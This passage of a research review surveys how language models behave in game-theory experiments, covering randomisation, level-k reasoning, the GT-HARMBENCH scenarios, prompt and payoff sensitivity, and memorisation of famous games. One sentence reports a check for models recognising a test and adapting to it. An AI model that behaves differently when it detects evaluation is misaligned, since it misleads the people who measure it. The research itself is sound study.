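For Haiku and Luna, the opponent's remaining gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Nemotron used the generator almost as often as Haiku but aimed for the wrong mix, choosing Left about 31% of the time at k = 8 instead of 12.5%. The gains are calculated for an opponent who has seen the model answer the same prompt, with the options in the same order, so a real opponent would usually gain less.

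Gemma 4's results show why frequencies alone are not enough to judge how well a model randomises. When it had the generator, its average distance from the equilibrium frequencies rose slightly, from 18.5 to 19.1 points, yet the opponent's gain fell by more than half. At k = 2, Gemma 4 always chose the first option without the generator but drew random numbers with it. Its average was about 50% in both cases, but its choices were unpredictable only when it drew random numbers.

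Running code can serve the same purpose, but *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out a trap. Programmers often fix the "seed" of a random-number generator so that they can repeat a result. If a model uses the same seed in every program it writes, it gets the same "random" number every time. Strong models can also produce fairly random numbers by working through a generator's arithmetic in writing, but this is slow. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another method that needs only a prompt. The model does several steps of arithmetic for each sample.

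### Exploiting a biased opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone, including opponents who play badly. Beating a bad player requires spotting the pattern in their moves and playing against it.

Early models had little of this skill. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (AAAI 2024), Fan and colleagues had models play ten rounds against simple programs. According to *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in that study, while GPT-4 could pick up basic patterns but was still worse than people.

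Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on rock-paper-scissors. They changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium was to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models played the three moves about equally often. This departure from equilibrium is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the published prompt does not give the exact payoffs, so players had to work them out from the results of each round.

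The next move depended on the result of the last round in half of the model runs and for 40% of people. After a loss, many models tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one. For example, after losing with rock against paper, they switched to scissors.

Zheng and colleagues then added two programs that followed a simple rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. One tended to repeat its move after a win, so the models' habit worked well, and they won 4.5 more rounds than they lost in a 50-round game. After winning with paper, the other tended to switch to rock, which beats the scissors that the models were about to play. Against this program, the same habit made the models lose 6.4 more rounds than they won. People beat both programs, so the models' success against the first seems to have been luck.

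Newer models do much better. Wang and colleagues had four models play 300-round games against 15 programs and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed rules, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. The people and the models all did little better than chance against the most complex of these programs, and GPT-OSS-120B got worse as the game went on.

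The researchers also used an automated search for short computer programs that predict each player's moves. The program that best fitted people counted only how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often one move followed another, which would explain how it noticed patterns that people missed. These programs are hypotheses that fit the data, and the models may not work this way internally.

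### How many steps ahead models reason

When two players try to predict each other, each can reason through any number of steps. Economists describe this with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

In the beauty contest, the best-known test, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player names about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. A level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches the equilibrium of 0 as k rises. People's first guesses average about 37. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which language models guessed closer to the equilibrium than people did.

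A low guess can lose. If everyone else averages 37, the winning number is about 25, and a player who names 0 loses. A model may also name 0 because the answer was in its training data. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) explains that the number of players matters too. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is never a worse choice than any other number, and a player can choose it without reasoning about the opponent.

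In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and so on. No pair of definite choices is stable, because each player wants to undercut the other until one asks for 11, when the other's best reply is to ask for 20.

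The equilibrium is therefore another mixed strategy. Asking for 20 always pays 20, so every other request in the mix must also pay 20 on average. For a request of 19, that means 19 + 20 × (the chance that the other player asks for 20) = 20, so the chance is 5%. The same calculation for lower requests gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15. A single request for 17 could come from three steps of reasoning or from a random draw.

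In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which each level of reasoning up to at least nine leads to a different move. In their version of the 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70 points, and undercutting by two earns a larger bonus than undercutting by one, so the textbook answer is wrong. In another game, five players sit in a ring and the correct moves run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so subtracting the same number each time soon gives a wrong move.

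The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two smaller open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models stayed accurate up to ten steps, compared with the about four that people reach in experiments. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Most mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from getting a step wrong. The study did not measure how many steps the models take by default.

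The past moves came from a formula for noisy best response, in which players usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(λ × payoff). When λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ rises, the player picks the best action more reliably. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and λ at 1, the best action is only 2.7 times as likely as the worst, so 30 moves reveal little about the opponent's level. At λ = 10, the best action is about 22,000 times as likely as the worst.

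Other estimates suggest that models reason a little further than people. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee that put reasoning models at about three steps in a set of guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people. Jia and colleagues (2025) evaluated 22 models using behavioural game theory. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the results show that written reasoning helps, but neither reasoning nor model size guarantees play close to equilibrium.

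A model's depth of reasoning can change with its position in the same game, so a single number for depth may not mean much. In Foster's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually reasoned one step as the row player, judging that the column player might well choose Left and so Top was worth the risk. As the column player, it reasoned two steps, predicting that the row player would be drawn to Top and choosing Right. The row player should have chosen Bottom against a column player who reasons that way.

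## The same payoffs told as a high-stakes story

Most of the prompts described so far gave the payoffs as points, but someone who wants a model's advice on dealing with a rival would describe the situation in words. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 such descriptions, each built on one of six standard two-player games. The stories are about weapons, elections, medical trials and similar matters, and the model recommends an action to one of the people involved.

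### Building the scenarios

The researchers started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 604 of the 1,612 usable entries as involving several parties whose choices affect one another. It then listed which of the six games could describe each of these risks. The researchers prompted it to be generous, so it matched each risk to three games on average, producing 1,816 risk-game pairs.

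For each combination, GPT-5.1 wrote the story twice, once from each player's point of view, in about 300 words and without game-theory terms. It also gave each outcome a payoff between −10 and 10. GPT-5.1 then graded the results for realism and for how clearly they matched the intended game, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. That left 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken, 317 stag hunts, 141 battles of the sexes, 180 coordination games in which players only need to match, and 28 "no conflict" games, a basic check in which one action is best for everyone.

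A program confirmed that the payoffs are in the right order in 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios. But the models see only the story in the main experiment, and this check doesn't show that the stories match the payoffs. To test the stories, two members of the research team read 30 of them and named the game each one described. They gave the same answer for 26, but that answer may not have been the intended game.

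### The autonomous-weapons scenario

In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over drones that can kill without human confirmation. Each side either accepts verifiable limits or speeds up deployment.

| | Rival limits | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **We limit** | Rough parity and less risk of accidental escalation (R) | The rival dominates the region, and the minister takes the blame (S) |
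| **We accelerate** | A decisive military edge and prestige (T) | An arms race with a constant risk of misfires (P) |

The minister calls the top-right outcome "by far my worst case" and the bottom-left one the best. The ranking is T > R > P > S, so accelerating is the dominant action. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limiting.

The model receives the rival's version of the story in a separate request, and the researchers combine the two answers into one outcome. They count the outcome as socially best only if both answers are "limit".

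### Three measures of what is best for both

Cobben and colleagues use three welfare functions, which are rules for scoring an outcome for the players as a group. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the two payoffs. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the payoff of whoever does worse. Nash welfare multiplies the players' gains, measuring each gain from the lowest payoff that player could get in the game. (It has nothing to do with Nash equilibrium except the name of the mathematician.)

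The three can disagree in a game of chicken:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs sum to 6 whether both players swerve or only one does, so the two outcomes have equal utilitarian welfare. The minimum payoff is 3 when both swerve and 1 when only one does. Each player's lowest payoff is 0, so the Nash product is 3 × 3 = 9 when both swerve and 5 × 1 = 5 when only one does. Both swerving therefore scores higher on the last two measures.

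About a third of the benchmark's chicken scenarios have a tie like this one, and in another 6% the sum is highest when only one player swerves. In the other five games, the same outcomes are always best by all three measures. The researchers mainly report the utilitarian score, which uses the sum and gives slightly more credit to aggressive play in chicken. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.54 in chicken by the sum but 0.40 by the minimum.

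### How the models scored

The models reached the socially best outcome in 61% of scenarios. The table shows the rates for selected models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the sexes | Stag hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
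| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The paper's abstract describes the 39% as agents failing to choose socially beneficial actions, but the score for each game depends on two answers, one for each side. GPT-5.2 cooperated for both sides in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas and for neither side in 21%. In most of the remaining 20% it presumably cooperated for only one side, so about 69% of its answers recommended cooperation.

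A low score also means different things in different games. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt hares may just be cautious. GPT-5.2 advised both sides to play safe in 42% of stag hunts and gave them mismatched advice in 27%.

Opus cooperated more reliably in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. This is strange if Opus picks the option with the best result for its client, because cooperating can be the better choice in the stag hunt but never in the prisoner's dilemma. The stories may explain the difference. In all seven prisoner's dilemmas that the paper prints, the cooperative option is also the careful one, such as limiting the weapons, reporting the breach or explaining the drug's risks to patients. A model that always recommends caution would score very well in those games but lower in the stag hunt, where GPT-5.1's instructions make the cooperative option the risky one.

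The results are stable when the wording stays the same. The researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, and a model's overall score typically varied by 1.6 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

### Adding the numbers and removing the story

Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, this lowered the share of socially best outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points and raised the share of equilibrium outcomes by 7.7 points. Most of the change came from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly changed, and Grok became more cooperative.

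Removing the story had a much larger effect. The models then received only the payoffs and two options called Action A and Action B. The table shows the share of socially best outcomes. The figures in the payoffs-only columns are the original scores plus the published changes.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs only | Stag hunt, story | Stag hunt, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
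| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.22 |

Opus, the most cooperative model in the stories, never reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without a story. This matches the one-shot experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, where almost every model defected. But Opus did better in the stag hunt without the story. It seems to follow the payoffs when given nothing else, but to respond to something other than the payoffs when given a story.

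In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, most models scored lower without the story. Opus's score fell from 0.68 to 0.11. A story can make one meeting point stand out, but a bare payoff table gives players little to go on except their own preferences, and two copies of a model that each choose their preferred option will fail to coordinate.

The order of the options mattered most in the coordination games, where two players who choose at random match half the time. With the payoffs stated, the models matched in about 85% of scenarios, and shuffling the options lowered that rate by 10.5 points. GPT-4o dropped from 69% to 52%, close to chance, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points.

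Choosing the first option can make sense in these games. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a standard called Alpha over one called Beta. Its explanation was that Alpha came first in the alphabet and in the text, and that the other player would notice this too. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point, and it works as long as both players see the options in the same order.

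### The reasoning behind good and bad outcomes

Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted 12,255 written explanations from four models into eight categories, and an explanation could belong to several. When the outcome was socially best, appeals to the total welfare of both sides were 21 percentage points more common, appeals to fairness were 13 points more common, and explanations based on maximising the player's own payoff were 27 points less common.

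These differences don't show that the reasoning caused the outcome. The analysis combines a model that nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (Opus) with two that rarely did (DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 30B), so part of the gap may only reflect differences in how the models write. The categories are also open to interpretation. Two human experts labelled 60 of the explanations, and among those with good outcomes, one found payoff maximisation in 33% and the other in 76%. Both found it more often when the outcome was bad.

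### Five sentences that change the situation

The researchers then tried to improve the outcomes by adding a short passage to each story. They tested five kinds on six models:

| Added passage | Change in socially best outcomes |
|---|---|
| An independent mediator recommends the cooperative action | +31 points |
| The other side has signed a contract to cooperate | +3 points |
| The other side says it intends to cooperate | Between these two |
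| Both sides have signed a contract with penalties for not cooperating | Between these two |
| The other side offers to pay for cooperation | Between these two |

The mediator's large effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because the passage tells the model which action to take. The effect shows that models follow a respected adviser's recommendation. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models had to decide for themselves whether to delegate to the mediator.

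The contract did little because it bound only the other player, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma is still just as tempted to defect. In chicken, such a contract creates a new temptation to drive straight, because that is the best reply to someone who is sure to swerve. Each copy of the model was told that the other had promised to swerve, and often both went straight. Crashes rose from 6% of scenarios to 38% with the contract and 26% with the message.

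### Is cooperation good advice?

*The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a LessWrong post about the project, describes the model as a counsellor to decision-makers. A counsellor normally serves the client, and the defence minister has said that being the only side to limit would be the worst outcome. Advice to limit turns out well only if the rival gets the same advice.

When both sides consult Opus, they nearly always cooperate. When the researchers paired Opus's answers with those of other models, both sides cooperated in only about 54% of prisoner's dilemmas. Because Opus almost always recommends cooperating, its own client would get the worst outcome in most of the remaining cases. The other side would do better than it would have against someone with a more suspicious adviser.

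These stories include reasons to cooperate that the payoffs leave out. In one, defecting means hiding a corrupted payments ledger from the regulator, and in another it means pressing patients to join a drug trial. A good adviser might refuse to recommend either, whatever the client stood to gain. A model that cooperates for this reason is protecting the public or the patients, so its score is weak evidence of how it treats the other player.

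Cooperation can also harm people outside the game. If two companies could both profit by hiding a safety defect, hiding it would be the cooperative choice, and it would score better on all three welfare functions because they count only the two players. A benchmark that included such stories would be more informative, because it would distinguish models that defect to protect the public from models that cooperate regardless of the harm to outsiders.

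### Scenarios written by a model

GPT-5.1 chose the games, wrote the stories and graded them, and it was also one of the models tested. It doesn't seem to have gained much from this, since its overall score of 0.64 is close to the average. But this is weak evidence, because nobody knows how it would have scored on stories it hadn't written.

A greater concern is that the stories are so alike. Each one describes all four outcomes and makes their ranking clear, and the filter removed stories that a reader could mistake for a different game. Real decisions are rarely this clear, and in the mapping stage a typical risk fit three games. Several of the tested models could also name the game when asked, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash right about 97% of the time. They may have been treating the stories as games they already knew, although in a separate check fewer than 1% of 2,666 written explanations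 showed a model recognising a test and adapting to it.

Having people or several different models write the scenarios would help. It would also help to reverse which action sounds responsible while keeping the payoffs the same.

### Friends, business partners and languages

*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that varied story and payoffs independently for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model played every combination of five stories and four games 300 times. In the stories, the players were heads of state, chief executives, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, colleagues competing for a promotion, or friends looking for a compromise. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and the harmony game, in which cooperating is the dominant action.

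GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the harmony game, and its choices depended more on the story than on the payoffs. Llama 2 responded to both. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs, cooperating in the stag hunt and the harmony game and defecting in the other two. The preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 broke this pattern only in the story about friends, where it cooperated in every game.

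Lorè and Heydari criticise GPT-4 for sorting the four games into only two groups, but its choices make sense for the payoffs in the experiment, which were 10, 5, 3 and 2 in different orders. Going straight in their game of chicken earns more on average if the other player has more than a one-in-six chance of swerving, and hunting the stag in their stag hunt earns more if the partner has more than a one-in-six chance of joining. A player who thinks the other has about an even chance of cooperating should therefore defect in chicken and cooperate in the stag hunt, as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 may also have simply picked the action that could earn 10, which would lead to the choices it made in all four games.

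*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) re-analysed published cooperation rates for three models and the same four games. It estimated that the story about friends raised cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with the business story, after a cautious downward adjustment.

In February 2025, Buscemi and colleagues had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards, varying the language and the players' personalities. Players generally cooperated more in English and so received lower penalties, especially GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Penalties stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese, particularly for Mistral Large. Players told to be selfish exploited those told to be cooperative.

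The models also responded sensibly to the size of the penalties. Mutual cooperation cost each player 2 and mutual defection 6 in the standard version, 2 and 8 in a mild version, and 5 and 8 in a harsh one. By the grim-trigger formula, cooperation needs at least a 33% chance of another round in the standard version, 25% in the mild one and 63% in the harsh one. On average, all four models cooperated most in the mild version and least in the harsh one. (In the harsh version, players who take turns exploiting each other also pay 5 a round on average, so full cooperation isn't the only good joint plan.)

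The researchers then retold the game as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with consequences such as starvation in place of numerical payoffs. They report that cooperation remained "consistently high", as in the original version. But they also say that players usually ended up defecting in the original version, so it is hard to tell how much the story affected cooperation.

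### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

A story can change what is at stake, so a model may have good reason to respond to it. By contrast, multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the ranking of the outcomes, the best replies and the equilibria unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should make the same choices.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by multiplying the standard penalties from Buscemi and colleagues' experiment by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Copies of five models played 10,000 ten-round games in five languages. Each player's prompt also said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" players minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

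| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Effect of personality, no penalty above 1 | Effect of personality, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed with the size of the penalties by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Some of these changes cancel out, so an average over the five models would hide most of them. The largest changes came among the smallest penalties, which were fractions.

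When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if their prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok also did so with larger penalties. Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but the models may have misread the penalties as gains. The penalty for cooperating is 2 if the other player cooperates and 10 if the other player defects, while the penalties for defecting are 0 and 6. If these numbers were gains, cooperating would be better in both cases, so a selfish player would choose it.

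Penalties are easy to misread as payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, printed the same penalties as if they were payoffs. In the 2026 experiment, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues say their checks do not establish whether the models understood the dilemma. If some misread it, the labels "cooperate" and "defect" mean little for those models, but their choices still changed when only the size of the numbers changed.

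### The same instruction as prose or a list

Even the layout of an instruction can matter more than the payoffs. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt described each player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, using a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

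GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. The gap between the two layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Moral language in the rules also raised cooperation. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

The prose and the list were meant to have the same meaning, but a model told to maximise its payoff over ten rounds still has to choose between cooperation and defection. A small difference in wording may be enough to change that choice, as with the one-sentence instructions that Pal and colleagues tested. Running the same game with several equivalent prompts would show how much a model's cooperation rate depends on the wording.

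## Memorised experiments and comparison with human players

The models' training data probably included many textbooks and papers that describe the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and how people usually play them. A model that makes a human-looking choice could be working out what to do or repeating a published result.

### The data-leakage objection

The dispute began in 2025, when Flint Ashery and two colleagues had language models play a naming game. They repeatedly paired the models at random and had both pick a name from the same list. Each model gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Whole populations settled on a single name, though each model knew only the results of its own games. The researchers concluded that a convention had emerged without anyone planning it, as happens among people.

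Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models could have learned from their training data how such games end. They showed the same rules to 14 models and asked what theory the set-up resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most identified the set-up as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice is best. Many also predicted that everyone would converge on one choice. Replacing the names with odd symbols would not help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model has seen, though it would also have to be worth studying.

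In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers answer that the models could not have learned from any book which name to choose. They also asked several models how many players there were, and all assumed two. With a single partner, it is best to keep using the first name that works. In a large population, that rule would leave different pairs using different names, yet the models still reached agreement. A small group of agents programmed to keep using a new name could also overturn an established one.

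These are good reasons to think that the models responded to what happened in the game. The reply is weaker for games with a famous result, as it concedes in a footnote about the ultimatum game. In informal tests in early 2024, most models said they based their choices in that game on the existing literature.

Payne and Alloui-Cros make a similar argument about their prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where the models met opponents that no earlier tournament had included. The models therefore couldn't have replayed a memorised sequence of moves, but they could still have followed a memorised strategy such as tit-for-tat, which a player can use against anyone.

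A model may recognise a game and still work out its choice, so asking whether it recognises the game also can't show whether it recalled the choice from training. To tell the two apart, researchers need a game in which recall and reasoning would lead to different choices.

### Changing the payoffs of famous games

Bin Tareaf built such games into SILICA, a set of experiments published in August 2026. SILICA tests 12 open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Seven are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Only one, R1-Distill 7B, had training in reasoning.

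Each game comes in four versions. The first is the standard game, the second has a new cover story and new labels, and the third also has different numbers. In the fourth, the payoffs no longer favour the textbook result:

| Game | Standard rule | Rule in the fourth version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defecting is dominant in a single round | Cooperating is dominant |
| Ultimatum game | The responder gets nothing for refusing | The responder gets 40 points for refusing |
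| 11–20 game | A bonus for asking for one less than the other player | A bonus for asking for more than the other player |
| Naming game | Matching pays | Mismatching pays |

Bin Tareaf also asked the models, separately from the games, whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers did not predict any of the behaviour that SILICA measured, so recognition is weaker evidence of copying.

### Forty points for refusing

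The ultimatum game is the most informative case. Two players divide 100 points, and in the standard game people often refuse offers below about a third. In a variant where the responder gets 40 points for refusing, a responder who wants points should refuse any offer below 40.

| Offer | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply if refusing pays 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Either | Accept | Accept |
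| Reply that copies the human threshold | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only the offers of 33 and 37 distinguish a player who calculates from one who copies. In the original design, models played against themselves, and seven of the nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model each of the nine offers in the table twenty times, in both the standard and the changed game.

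R1-Distill refused the offers from 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted the rest. Bin Tareaf reports that it was the only model with its threshold in the right place. These are the thresholds of some of the others, where a threshold is the highest offer that the model generally refused:

| Model | Refusing pays 0 | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for a player who wants points** | None | 37 or 40 |
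| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | None |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 mini had no threshold in the changed game because their refusals were too inconsistent. The other three models had the same threshold in both games.

Some of these verdicts are questionable. Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as falling short, but refusing an offer of 40 loses nothing, so a threshold of 40 is as good as 37. Bin Tareaf also counts Mistral as moving the wrong way because its threshold fell, but the lower threshold was closer to the right answer.

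Qwen3-32B accepted every offer in the standard game, where a model copying the literature should have refused low offers, as people do. This weakens the claim that it is the clearest case of a memorised threshold. The claim is based on a different version of the game, in which the model stopped refusing at about the point where people do in the standard game. Concern for the proposer would also explain its choices. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, accepting 37 leaves the responder 3 points worse off than refusing and gives the proposer 63.

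The mistakes also lost few points. Across the nine offers in the changed game, perfect play earns 375 points, copying the human threshold earns 365 and refusing everything earns 360. Qwen3-8B did worse because it accepted everything, which earns only 290. An average refusal rate would not show these differences. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5-7B refused nearly every offer even in the standard game, so in the changed game they would seem to be following the payoffs.

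The ultimatum results therefore show that most of these models responded poorly to a change in payoffs, but not that they had memorised the answer. R1-Distill's result suggests that training in reasoning helps, though one model is not enough evidence to establish that.

### Defecting when cooperation pays more

The prisoner's dilemma gives better evidence of memorisation. In the fourth version, cooperating earns more in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is common and sensible in the ordinary game, but in this version it only loses points. A model that had misread the payoffs would have defected in earlier rounds as well. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the last round with no incentive to do so.

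Familiar words can have a similar effect on larger models. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" swapped, so that the option called "Defect" earned less. GPT-4.1 chose "Defect" every time. It usually answered with a single token, which left no room to reason in writing. It may have learned that "Defect" is the right answer to a prisoner's dilemma and applied that without checking the payoffs. A Gemini model chose the better-paying option 79% of the time.

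Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the same labels had the opposite effect on three open models. When Llama 3 70B and two Qwen2.5 models answered directly, they always cooperated if the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not if the labels were neutral. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs did not have this effect. Moral associations could explain why these models cooperated, and a textbook association could explain why GPT-4.1 defected, but neither experiment tested the cause directly.

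A third kind of test uses games that have no name or history. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B random zero-sum payoff tables and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. They counted a game as a success if the best of the model's four attempts was close to equilibrium. The model played textbook games perfectly but succeeded on only 34% of random games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Showing it three solved examples lowered the two-action rate to 10%.

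However, random games are also harder than the famous ones, and the model had to answer in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time, so formatting can account for a very low score. After Nie and colleagues trained the 9B model on solved games with two and three actions, its success rate on five-action games rose from 2% to 61%, so it had learned a method it could apply to games it hadn't seen.

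*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* proposes more broadly that models retrieve the textbook solution to a famous game, while people depart from it because they can't do the full calculation. This theory predicts that models will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. That fits several newer models, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in one of the comparisons the paper lists. Retrieval could also produce cooperation if a model retrieves descriptions of how people play, or moral advice about the game. Because retrieval could explain either result, the theory is hard to test without knowing what was in the model's training data.

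### Shared names, shared lists

In SILICA's naming game, twenty-four copies of a model met in pairs and chose from ten names. Six of the models appeared to agree immediately. In the five whose full records Bin Tareaf kept, both players in each of the first twenty pairs chose the first name in the list. It looked as if the models had skipped the negotiation because they had memorised the outcome.

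But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, the five models took between 75 and 129 meetings to establish a convention, instead of 50, the minimum the test needs to detect one. All five still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for it, but the shared order had hidden a period of real adjustment. A standard simulation with simple programmed agents takes about 2,076 meetings to establish a convention.

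These results partly support both sides. The models did adapt to one another, as Flint Ashery and colleagues argued, but what they had learned in training made agreement much easier. They also differed from people in how large a committed minority was needed to overturn a convention. In human groups, 21–25% is enough. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point, two tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%.

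### The order of two options

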